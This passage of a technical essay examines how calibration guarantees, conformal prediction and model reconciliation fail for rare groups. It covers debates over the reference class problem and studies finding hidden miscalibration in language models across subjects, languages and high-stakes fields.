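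Nobody knows $d$ in advance, so statisticians usually estimate it from how much the groups differ from one another. This works well for most groups. It works worst for a group very different from the rest, and a rare group with dangerous errors could easily be one.

The developer also chooses the broader class. Suppose the model is right on 85% of other questions about children. Pooling the dosing questions equally with those would give an estimate of 55% instead of 39%. More data would make this choice matter less, since $w$ approaches 1 as the group grows, but a developer with plenty of data wouldn't need to pool.

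### The same limit in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set or range of answers instead of a confidence score, and guarantees how often that set or range will contain the truth. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The aim is for such statements to be right for at least 95% of patients, however the data are distributed.

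The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts with a model that predicts a single number. The developer measures the model's errors on $n$ patients it wasn't trained on and sorts them from smallest to largest. The error in position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, becomes the margin on either side of each new prediction. This works because a new patient's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, as long as that patient comes from the same population as the others.

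But the 95% is an average over all patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right more than 95% of the time for older patients. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how bad this can get, as part of a study that found poor coverage for many high-risk groups in Alzheimer's forecasts. If a group has share $s$, its coverage can fall below 95% by at most

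$$\frac{0.05\,(1-s)}{s}.$$

The method may miss 5% of patients overall, and all the misses could fall in one group, so a group's miss rate can be as high as $\alpha$ divided by its share of patients. That can exceed the overall 5% rate by 5 points for a group with half the patients and by 45 points for a group with a tenth of them. For a group with a 5% share, the excess can reach 95 points, so the guarantee allows every range in the group to be wrong.

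A patient would prefer a 95% guarantee that holds for people with exactly their characteristics. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that no useful method can provide this for every individual without assumptions about the data. When characteristics such as weight vary continuously, the data almost never include another patient with exactly the same values. Outcomes at those exact values could be completely different from the rest of the data, so only a range of infinite average length could guarantee 95% coverage there.

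Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require 95% coverage in every group containing at least 10% of patients, but not in smaller groups. A trivial way to do this is to make the ranges much wider, so that they cover 99.5% of patients overall instead of 95%. Then even if all the misses fell in one group containing a tenth of patients, that group's miss rate would be only 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better, because with detailed enough records, a finite sample can't exclude the possibility that some group defined by those records contains all the misses.

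Guarantees are possible for a limited list of groups. Barber and colleagues' method computes a margin for each large enough group on the list and gives each patient the widest margin among the groups they belong to. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) improved on this with a partly random method that achieves exactly the desired coverage in every group on any finite list, even if the groups overlap. Multicalibration guarantees are likewise possible for a limited list of groups but not for every possible group.

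Rare groups remain a problem even when the list of groups is short. At 95% coverage, a group needs at least 19 cases for its own margin. With fewer, the position $0.95(n+1)$ lies beyond the end of the sorted list of errors, so the range is, strictly, infinite. A developer who uses the largest observed error instead gets average coverage of $n/(n+1)$, which is 83% with five cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that finer groups make this worse because they split the data into smaller pieces.

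Even 19 cases provide only a weak guarantee, because the 95% is an average over all the samples of 19 that the developer might have collected. In about one sample in seven, the resulting margin covers less than 90% of future patients in the group. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that this spread matters most in safety-critical uses, where a developer deploys one model and can't average over many. According to *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), the coverage error of the best possible methods is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases per group, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

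More data doesn't fix every kind of poor coverage. Zhong and colleagues note that a group may be poorly covered because it is rare or because its errors are more extreme than the population's. In the second case, a margin computed from all patients will be too narrow for the group however many patients there are. Computing a separate margin for the group solves this, but that margin then depends on the group's small sample. They suggest reusing data across several training splits to enlarge the sample, and using the population's margin as a minimum for groups that are rare and also have more extreme errors.

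### Weighting errors by cost

Even with unlimited data, ECE weights errors by how common they are, not by how much harm they do. A one-point error on 3,000 trivia questions counts as much as a 30-point error on 100 drug doses.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 9,900 general questions and 100 dosing questions to choose between them. Neither version ever gives a general question and a dosing question the same confidence score, so errors on one subject can't cancel errors on the other.

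| | Error on general questions | Error on dosing questions | ECE | Cost-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2 points | 30 points | 2.3 points | 16.1 points |
| Version B | 4 points | 5 points | 4.0 points | 4.5 points |

By ECE, version A is clearly better. The last column assumes that a point of error on a dosing answer does 100 times as much harm as a point on a general answer. It multiplies each group's number of answers $n_g$ by a cost $c_g$:

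$$\frac{\sum_g c_g\,n_g\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_g-\text{confidence}_g\,\right|}{\sum_g c_g\,n_g}.$$

By this measure version B is much better. The figure of 100 is invented, but version B is still better whenever a dosing error is more than about eight times as bad as a general one.

A developer could include the same costs in the definition of multicalibration, so that the limit on a group's squared error becomes $\alpha$ divided by the product of its share and its cost. A group with a 1% share and a cost of 100 would then have a limit of 0.01, the same as all cases pooled.

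Somebody has to decide how much harm to assign to miscalibration in each group, and a single value per group is crude because the harm depends on what people do with the scores. Suppose checking a dose takes a pharmacist 1 unit of time and an unchecked wrong dose does harm equivalent to 20 units. The pharmacist should then check every answer whose confidence is below 95%. If the model states 80% when its accuracy is 53%, the pharmacist would check the answer at either figure, so the 27-point error does no harm. If it states 97% when its accuracy is 90%, the pharmacist skips the check and the expected loss doubles from 1 unit to 2, so this 7-point error is worse than the 27-point one. Tests based on actual decisions, like the umbrella test in Gopalan and Hu's work, would detect this difference, but they require knowing how people will use the scores.

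Cost weights also magnify noise. In the comparison of the two versions, the 100 dosing answers carry half the weight. If the model is right on about 80% of them, that figure typically varies by chance by 4 points from one sample to the next, which moves the cost-weighted error by about 2 points. That is small compared with the gap between versions A and B, but a developer choosing between two closer versions would need a pharmacist to check several hundred more doses.

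## The dispute over whether multicalibration answers the reference class problem

The theorems in the last three sections start from a list of groups or tests, so it is still an open question whether they solve Venn's problem or just leave it to whoever writes the list. Roth and Tolbert think the problem mostly goes away when a model makes predictions about many people. The philosopher Hu thinks calibration on a list does nothing to solve it. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that it was never really a problem.

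### When two models disagree

Suppose a hospital scores patients on their risk of readmission and sends nurses to visit those with the highest scores. It has two equally accurate models, both calibrated in every group anyone has checked, but they give many patients very different scores. Which patients get a visit therefore depends on which model the hospital uses. Computer scientists call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity, and it looks like the reference class problem repeated for thousands of patients.

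Roth and Tolbert concede that data can't settle the right probability for one patient, but they argue that data can reveal errors when two models disagree about many patients. Those patients are themselves a reference class, and at least one of the models must be measurably wrong about it.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, turned this idea into a procedure called Reconcile. It takes two models and two settings, $\varepsilon$ for how large a difference counts as a disagreement and $\alpha$ for how many disagreements are tolerable:

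1. Find all the cases where the two scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Stop if they make up less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total.
2. Split them into cases where the first model's score is higher and cases where the second model's is higher.
3. In each part, compare the observed frequency with each model's average score. Pick the part and the model with the largest error, counting both the size of the part and how far off the model is.
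4. Shift that model's scores in that part so that their average matches the observed frequency, and return to step 1.

The split in step 2 prevents cancellation. Without it, two models could disagree by 30 points about everyone and still have the same average.

Suppose two scorers rate the thousand answers from the first section. Scorer A gives every answer 80%. Scorer B also gives 80% to the general questions, but gives 57% to the 80 answers about adults' doses and 25% to the 20 about children's. With both settings at 0.05, the scorers disagree about the 100 dosing answers, of which 53 are right. B's average for those answers is about 51%, which is closer to 53% than A's 80% is, so Reconcile lowers A's scores for them to 53%. Reconcile used the scorers' disagreement to find this group, so nobody had to list drug dosing as a category.

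### Why the procedure stops

The proof resembles the one for the multicalibration algorithm. If the models disagree on at least a fraction $\alpha$ of cases, one of the two parts contains at least $\alpha/2$ of all cases. Within that part, the models' averages differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Whatever the observed frequency is, at least one average must be off by $\varepsilon/2$ or more. Correcting a model lowers its Brier score by the part's share times the squared error, so some available correction lowers it by at least

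$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

Rounding the corrections to a grid can reduce each correction's improvement in Brier score by up to half. Brier scores can't fall below zero, so if the models start with scores $B_1$ and $B_2$, the procedure stops after at most $16(B_1+B_2)/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. Every correction makes a model more accurate, so neither model's owner has a statistical reason to refuse one.

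Roth and Tolbert estimate that making two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases. Both figures leave out constants. With the constant included, the limit on rounds rises to 25,600, which is still little work for a computer.

The data requirement is less certain. In 2023, Roth and colleagues used a cruder argument to derive a formula, which they published with its constants. It requires roughly a billion labelled cases to guarantee agreement on 90% of cases, though worst-case formulas like this usually far overstate the data needed. Neither estimate depends on how complicated the models are or how much the hospital records about each patient.

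The procedure has worked well in tests. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it on five standard datasets, including COMPAS and a set of German credit records. They used four methods to build pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions. Reconcile finished quickly and left the models in each pair almost identical.

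Researchers still find equally good models that disagree, and Roth and colleagues blame the usual practice of searching within a fixed family, such as decision trees of limited depth. Two of these trees can disagree yet be equally good, and there may be no better tree of that depth. Correcting a tree can produce a model outside the family.

### What can remain in the last 5%

After the correction, scorer A gives 53% to every dosing answer. Scorer B gives 57% to answers about adults' doses, which is close enough to count as agreement. They still differ by 28 points on children's doses, but Reconcile stops because those are only 2% of the answers. Parents who use A will see 53% on answers that are right 25% of the time, even though B's figure was correct from the start.

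Roth and colleagues give a formula for how far apart two reconciled models can be on any group $E$. If $p_1(E)$ and $p_2(E)$ are their average scores in the group, then

$$|p_1(E)-p_2(E)|\le\frac{\alpha}{\Pr[x\in E]}+\varepsilon.$$

With both settings at 0.05, the limit is 10 points for all cases together, 15 points for a group with half of them, and 55 points for a group with a tenth. For a group with 5% of the cases, the limit exceeds 100 points and so has no effect. A domain with 1% of the cases can therefore fall entirely within the 5% where the models may still disagree, with one model scoring every answer in it 0 and the other scoring every answer 1.

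Bringing the limit for that domain down to 10 points requires an $\alpha$ of 0.0005, a hundred times smaller. By the 2023 analysis, the data needed grows as $1/\alpha^3$, so this would take about a million times as many labelled cases. Running Reconcile on that domain alone would need far fewer. But then somebody has to pick the domain in advance, a choice the procedure seemed to make unnecessary.

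Rarity also limits one of the more attractive findings of Behzad and colleagues. They reconciled many models one after another and found that a single model with accurate scores for a minority group was enough to improve the others' scores for that group. Averaging the models doesn't guarantee this improvement. But the group has to be large enough, and the group of children's doses in the example above is too small.

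Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, a man in the leftover 1% after two models have come to agree about everyone else. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They answer that few people are like him, so an institution can send these cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours the person. That seems reasonable for a parole board. But a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would have to refer 10,000 of them to experts, and its developer would have to keep both models running to know which ones. Roth and colleagues also warn that there may be many more people like Kasey if the sample doesn't represent the population.

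### Agreement without accuracy

In the example, both scorers gave the general questions 80%, and 83% of those answers were right. Reconcile did not correct this three-point error because the scorers agreed. If B had also given 80% to the dosing answers, the procedure would have stopped before making any correction. Language models trained on much the same text could easily share a mistake about children's doses. Roth and colleagues acknowledge, under the heading "Agreement is Guaranteed; Not Truth", that models can agree and still be wrong.

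They suggest a partial remedy, which they call a contestable model. Anyone can submit a rule that defines a group, and the system corrects the model if the group's share multiplied by its error exceeds a threshold. The same set of labelled cases can be reused for a very large number of submissions. A paediatrician who distrusted the model could submit "questions about children's doses" without building a rival model.

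But the threshold falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of labelled cases. For children's doses at the original 80%, share times error is 0.02 × 0.55, or 0.011, so, ignoring constants, the system would need about 750,000 labelled cases before it could accept the paediatrician's complaint.

Agreement about probabilities doesn't guarantee good decisions either, as *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) shows. Reconciled models can still lead people to take different actions, sometimes with much higher losses. To see how, take the pharmacist from the previous section, who spends 1 unit of effort checking a dose, loses 20 units if an unchecked dose is wrong, and skips the check at 95% confidence or above. Suppose the cases in dispute are of two equally common kinds:

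| Kind of answer | Actually right | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Rare drugs | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The average score was 85% and the average accuracy was 95%, so Reconcile adds 10 points to every score. The Brier score improves, but the pharmacist now skips the check on rare drugs, and the average loss rises from 1 unit to 1.5. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* therefore adapts the procedure to account for decisions as well as probabilities.

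### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Many writers on fairness think calibration within groups is valuable because it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. The philosopher Brian Hedden says calibrated scores have the same evidential value regardless of a person's group. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman worries that if a high score means something different for black and white defendants, nobody knows how much to trust it. Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that calibration conflicts with equal error rates, wrote that calibration justifies treating people with the same score alike.

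Hu calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that it assumes a solution to the reference class problem without offering one. In the main example, everyone in eight equal-sized groups has a risk score of 8 out of 10, and the table gives the percentage who turn out to have the predicted outcome.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
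| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

An auditor who checked race, age and every combination of the two would find perfect calibration. But for Emily, a white woman aged 20, a score of 8 means 80% if she is classed by race or age, 67.5% if by sex, and 70% if by all three.

A supporter of multicalibration would add sex to the list, and Emily's score would fall to 70%. Hu accepts that adding groups can make predictions more accurate. But adding sex doesn't establish that 70% is the right figure for Emily, because another attribute might change it again. As long as an algorithm makes mistakes about some people, some way of grouping people will show miscalibration.

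Hu also presents a dilemma. To know that calibration by race gives scores the same meaning across races, one must already know that race is the right reference class for every person scored, so that learning someone's age or disability would never change the probability. But anyone with a general method for finding the right class could look up its frequency directly and wouldn't need calibration to show what the score means. The second half of the dilemma is less convincing, because the person who reads a score is usually not the person who calibrated it. A pharmacist who sees "53%" next to a dose, for example, doesn't have the records needed to look up a frequency.

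### The group of people the model gets wrong

The strongest form of Hu's claim is that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because any other predictor is miscalibrated on the group of people it gets wrong.

The obvious reply is that nobody could have identified this group in advance, which is the reason Hébert-Johnson and colleagues gave for leaving such groups out of multicalibration.

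According to Roth and colleagues, if recorded features had to define the groups, a model calibrated in every group would give scores equal to the true probabilities, which needn't be 0 or 1. A model that gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would qualify, although it could never predict which tosses would come up heads. Hu allows any collection of particular people to be a group, so the groups can separate people by outcome, like heads from tails. Neither kind of calibration is achievable with a realistic amount of data.

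The reply defeats the construction, but it doesn't help Emily, because her sex was on record and anyone could have checked it before the outcome. The argument about meaning requires only that one relevant group be missing from the list, and that group can be as ordinary as women or children's doses.

A defender of the Same Meaning picture could make a weaker claim about groups, that a score of 8 means the same on average for white people as for black people. Hu replies that algorithms score people, not groups, and that an accurate average is little comfort to someone whose own score is misleading. Hedden prefers a claim in between, that a miscalibrated algorithm treats people differently because of their group. Hu answers that a statistic can't establish this, because Emily belongs to many groups and the numbers don't show which of them, if any, explains her score.

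Hu allows that calibration could still help people find other kinds of unfairness, and that anyone who values guarantees to groups can keep valuing it. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, came to a similarly limited view by comparing examples. They found that miscalibration between groups is discriminatory in some examples but not in others, and concluded that arguments from single examples don't generalise.

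Hu's disagreement with Roth and Tolbert is smaller than it appears. Hu cites the Reconcile paper and objects only that better predictions don't give scores a consistent meaning. Roth and colleagues say they haven't resolved the reference class problem, and claim only to have removed most of its practical importance. They count how many people two models can disagree about, while Hu asks what a score means for one of those people.

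### Choosing the sets of interest

Höltgen rejects the search for Emily's true probability, arguing that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and turns the simplified version into a number. Different methods give different numbers, none of which is a property of Emily. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on data from women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks it was right to treat this as her own risk, though the figure depends on the method.

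The reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because one can choose a method that promises calibration on the "sets of interest". This resembles Hájek's view that all probabilities are relative to a condition, but Hájek left open which one to act on. Höltgen proposes choosing based on what is at stake.

Let $u_i(1)$ be the value to somebody of answer $i$ being right and $u_i(0)$ its value if wrong. As before, $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_i$ is the confidence score. If the scores add up to the number of right answers in every set of cases with the same stakes, then

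$$\sum_i\big[p_i\,u_i(1)+(1-p_i)\,u_i(0)\big]=\sum_i\big[y_i\,u_i(1)+(1-y_i)\,u_i(0)\big].$$

The left side is the total value the scores predict, and the right side is the total people actually get. The proof takes one set at a time. All members of a set have the same stakes, so the set's total depends only on the number of right answers, which the scores predict correctly.

Suppose a wrong general answer does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 20. The thousand scores of 80% predict 180 wrong general answers and 20 wrong doses, or 580 units of harm. The actual errors are 153 wrong general answers and 47 wrong doses, or 1,093 units. The scores are perfectly calibrated overall, but the harm is nearly twice what they predict.

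This is a good reason for testing drug doses separately, and it doesn't require knowing what causes the errors. It also treats rare groups better than the usual definition of multicalibration. Höltgen's approximate version of calibration permits less error in sets with higher stakes.

But the stakes depend on whose losses we count. Suppose a company loses one subscription for every wrong answer, so all thousand answers have the same stakes for it. Its scores predict 200 lost subscriptions, and it loses 200. Parents who ask about children's doses care about only 20 of those answers. The scores predict 4 errors among them, but there are 15. The company and the parents could both follow Höltgen's advice and want different methods, but only the company chooses which method to use.

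Höltgen acknowledges a related difference between doctors and patients. A doctor makes similar decisions about many patients and can rely on the overall results. A patient may choose a treatment for breast cancer only once, and calibration is too much to hope for on so few decisions. Good calibration in the past still gives the patient some reason to trust the prediction, but Höltgen suggests more caution than for many small decisions. Venn made the same distinction between the insurer and John Smith, so calling this "not actually a problem" seems to adopt the insurer's point of view.

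### Facts and values

Counting could settle a good part of this dispute. Researchers can count how often two models disagree and check whether the disagreements are concentrated in one subject. They can also check whether women with a score of 8 have the outcome less often than men with the same score. It is also a factual question whether a simple rule could have identified a model's errors beforehand, though failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

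No data can help determine whether Emily has a true probability. Roth and colleagues point out that Reconcile works whether or not the world is deterministic, so a developer does not need to answer this question.

Other disagreements are about values, and no amount of counting would settle them. The philosopher Benjamin Eva describes an algorithm that scores drivers only by their credit record, an example Hu discusses at length. The four groups are the same size.

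| Drivers | Risk score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

Old drivers are safer than young drivers with the same credit score if the score is good, and more dangerous if it is bad. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both ages because it overestimates the risk of old drivers with good credit and underestimates the risk of those with bad credit, and these errors offset each other. Eva would decide in advance which groups matter, on social and historical grounds, and require fair treatment only between those groups. Hu accepts the figures but objects that old drivers with good credit gain nothing from the lenient treatment of those with bad credit, and that the algorithm divides young drivers by credit score, which has no bearing on their risk.

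Eva defends the same cancellation that hid the dosing errors. If errors in one person's favour can make up for errors against another, an accurate average is enough. That is easier to accept when errors are small or when the same people get both kinds. It is hard to accept for drug doses, because a parent who gets a wrong answer isn't compensated when somebody else's answer about a state capital is given too little confidence.

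The 5% setting in the Reconcile example is also a value judgement, though it looks technical. It lets two models disagree by any amount on a subject that makes up less than 5% of the questions. A developer who cared equally about every answer could reasonably accept that. A developer who cared more about children's doses would have to lower the setting and pay for more labels, or run the procedure only on dosing questions.

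## Experiments that look for hidden miscalibration in language models

Researchers can check a language model's calibration on any group of questions they think of, such as those about drug doses, but errors in groups nobody has thought of are harder to find. In May 2026, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar published an algorithm that searches for such groups using only the questions, the confidence scores and a record of which answers were right. Other researchers chose groups beforehand, comparing languages, subjects or kinds of medical evidence. Both approaches have found large errors that don't show up in overall figures, though some of the most striking results rest on few cases or doubtful labels.

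### Averaging errors among similar questions

The algorithm starts by computing a signed error for each answer, which is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence score. At 80% confidence, the error is +0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. A perfectly calibrated model produces both values, so a single error can't show miscalibration, but the average over similar questions can. That average is −0.55 for the answers about children's doses in the thousand-answer example.

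Around any question $x$, the algorithm takes a weighted average in which more similar questions count for more:

$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},\qquad K(x,x_i)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\phi$ gives each question a position in space. The weight $K$ is near 1 for questions that are close together and falls toward 0 with distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. A negative $\hat\delta(x)$ means the model is overconfident on questions like $x$.

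The result depends on which questions count as similar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network to choose the positions, using the numbers inside the language model after it has read the question. They train it to make the average of $\hat\delta(x)^2$ as large as possible, which favours positions that keep overconfident and underconfident answers apart. In the thousand-answer example, the average is zero when one neighbourhood contains everything, because the errors cancel. Separating the dosing questions from the rest raises it to 0.0081, and also separating children's doses from adults' raises it to 0.0101.

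Putting every answer in its own neighbourhood would give a far higher 0.16, but it would reveal only which answers happened to be right. The training therefore penalises any neighbourhood whose weights add up to less than 20. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also choose the algorithm's settings on separate data, by checking whether adding $\hat\delta(x)$ to the scores improves the Brier score. They report results on test questions that were not used for training or for choosing the settings.

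The penalty makes rare groups hard to find. The network trains on 1,024 questions at a time, so a neighbourhood has to cover about 2% of them to avoid the penalty. A group that makes up 1% of the questions will tend to be averaged with its neighbours.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the algorithm on artificial data with known errors. The data had three clusters of cases, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated, which together looked almost perfectly calibrated. The algorithm's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. The researchers also trained a network to predict each answer's error directly, which is closer to the auditor that Kim and colleagues used for multiaccuracy. That method failed when overconfident and underconfident regions alternated rapidly, even with a larger network and more training.

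### What the search found

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then searched the answers of 12 base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot. The models came from four families and had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Three of the four datasets contain multiple-choice questions, on many academic subjects in MMLU and MMLU-Pro and on medicine in MedMCQA. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies and a record of which one a person preferred.

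For each model and dataset, they put test questions with $\hat\delta(x)$ below −0.05 in an overconfident region and those with $\hat\delta(x)$ above +0.05 in an underconfident one. They measured calibration in each region with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on bin edges. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06.

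| Dataset | Models with a gap of at least 0.06 | Largest gap | Share of test questions in that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 0.132 | 36% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 41% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.110 | 0.7% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.084 | 39% |

It isn't clear how large these regions usually are. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worse region held 41% of test questions on average in the 18 combinations, but the sizes they list for those combinations average 26%. By either figure, most of the regions contain common kinds of question. The exception is the 0.7% region on MMLU-Pro, which has about eight test questions, too few to draw conclusions from.

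A search through many possible regions can turn up a bad-looking one by chance. To check for this, the researchers reran the whole procedure on six combinations after shuffling which training answers counted as right. The real gap was larger than the shuffled one in all six. For the smallest Llama model on MedMCQA, the gap was 0.084 with real labels and zero with shuffled ones. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, it was 0.135 with real labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones, so the algorithm could produce nearly half the gap without learning anything about which questions the model got wrong. That shuffled gap alone would have passed the 0.06 threshold. Since the researchers ran this check on only six combinations, all chosen because their errors had already looked uneven, some of the 18 might fail it.

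The HH-RLHF results also need a different interpretation, because the score is the model's probability that people preferred the first of two replies. An "overconfident" region is therefore one where the model overestimates that probability. This is a real error, and it accounts for seven of the 18 combinations, but it isn't overconfidence about the model's own answer.

The results for medicine depended on the model family. On MedMCQA, the three Llama models had gaps between 0.064 and 0.084, and the three Ministral models had gaps of about 0.05. The gap was at most 0.004 for the six Qwen3 and Gemma models. With about 19,000 test questions, that is good evidence that the algorithm could not have identified a large group of medical questions on which these six models were badly miscalibrated. It is much weaker evidence about their calibration on a topic as narrow as children's doses.

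When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar plotted Qwen3-8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, both the overconfident and the underconfident region contained a mix of subjects. A developer who checked calibration subject by subject could therefore have missed the miscalibration, as with the computer-security questions that Fedorova and colleagues examined. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar can correct the confidence scores in each region, but they don't explain what its questions have in common, so nobody could warn users which questions to be careful with.

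In several model families, larger models had more uneven errors. On HH-RLHF, the gap for Qwen3 rose from 0.083 to 0.101 and then 0.132 as the model grew from 1.7 billion to 4 billion and then 8 billion parameters. The gap for Ministral on the same data didn't rise steadily with size, going from 0.060 to 0.003 and then 0.118. One suggested explanation for the trend is that larger models improve faster on some subjects than on others. The largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, so extending the trend to the models behind the leading chatbots would be a guess.

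### English and other languages

Language is an easier group to check because the language of a question is obvious. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families, with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, on two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions, one covering 15 languages and the other 122. The table gives ECE, in points, for the 15-language set.

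| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

Seven of the eight were worse calibrated outside English. Olmo3 was the exception, mainly because it was so badly calibrated in English.

These errors would be easy to miss in a service whose users mostly write in English. If 95% of the questions put to LLaMA3 were in English and the rest were spread evenly over the other 14 languages, its pooled ECE would be at most 5.5 points. A developer would probably be pleased with that number, even though the model's ECE in Hindi would be 28 points.

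The direction of the error also matters. LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English, which makes people waste time checking correct answers. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in both English and the other languages, which is more dangerous.

The amount of training text in a language probably explains part of the difference. Qwen2.5 was trained on 29 languages and Qwen3 on 119, and the gap between English and the rest fell from 5.5 points to 1.6. The two models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. On the set with 122 languages, LLaMA3 also had worse Brier scores in languages with fewer web pages (a rank correlation of −0.59). But Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so some of that correlation may reflect lower accuracy in those languages rather than misplaced confidence.

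LLaMA3's headline figure of 23.1 may not be exact, because some of the numbers behind it are inconsistent. In Chinese, its ECE is 41.9 points and its Brier score is 0.196. An average error of 42 points adds at least 0.42², or about 0.176, to the Brier score. That leaves at most 0.02 for the variation in outcomes among answers with the same confidence score. But only 23% of the Chinese answers were right, and the confidence scores barely separated them from the wrong ones, so that variation should be close to 0.18. Either the two measures come from different versions of the scores or one of them is wrong. The general finding doesn't depend on these numbers, since confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better in English than in other languages for all eight models.

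Zhou and colleagues traced some of the problem to the models' final layer. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and researchers normally read its confidence from the last one. That layer gave the best-calibrated scores in English, but a slightly earlier layer did better in nearly all the other languages. They explain this by arguing that training mostly on English adapts the final layer to English and makes it worse for other languages.

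### Finance, law and medicine

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared calibration across several high-stakes fields. They tested six reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer) with 4 billion to 33 billion parameters. After each answer, the model rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

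One of the models, Qwen3-8B, was almost perfectly calibrated on BBH, a collection of difficult general reasoning tasks, but extremely overconfident on FinQA, which asks for calculations from company financial reports.

| Questions | Answers | Right | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning (BBH) | 6,068 | 82% | 1.8 points |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 4,384 | 94% | 11.1 points |
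| Law (LegalBench) | 20,720 | 68% | 16.8 points |
| Finance (FinQA) | 1,038 | 37% | 40.3 points |

If nearly all of Qwen3-8B's calibration error on the finance questions was overconfidence, its average stated confidence on them was about 77%. On general reasoning, it must have been between 80% and 84%. The model's accuracy was less than half as high on finance as on general reasoning, but its confidence hardly changed. Anyone who tested it only on general reasoning would have concluded that its stated confidence was trustworthy.

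Finance also illustrates dilution. Its 1,038 answers are 2.2% of the model's 48,065 test answers, so they can add at most 0.9 points to a pooled ECE.

Some of the finance error may come from the grading. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, graded the open-ended answers and may have marked some correct ones wrong.

The medical results are harder to believe. All six models got between 23% and 29% of the MedMCQA questions right, which is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the benchmark as exceptionally challenging because almost every method of estimating confidence failed on it. But Qwen3-8B, which scored 28% on MedMCQA, scored 77% on MMLU-Pro, where questions can have up to ten options. It seems unlikely that a model could do so well on one exam and know nothing on the other. A missing or scrambled answer key would explain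 the scores and would also make any confident model look badly miscalibrated.

Another result points to problems with the data. Magistral-Small scored 4% on the mathematics questions, while the other five models scored between 84% and 94%. The limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have cut off Magistral-Small's reasoning before it reached an answer. Until someone checks the benchmark's labels, it is better evidence about finance and law than about medicine.

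### Four right answers out of nine

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) is a smaller study with the opposite strengths, since Nazzal wrote the cases and knew the intended answers. The 45 invented patients had symptoms that could come from Alzheimer-type decline or from depression, which can also impair memory. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete, with three patients for each combination.

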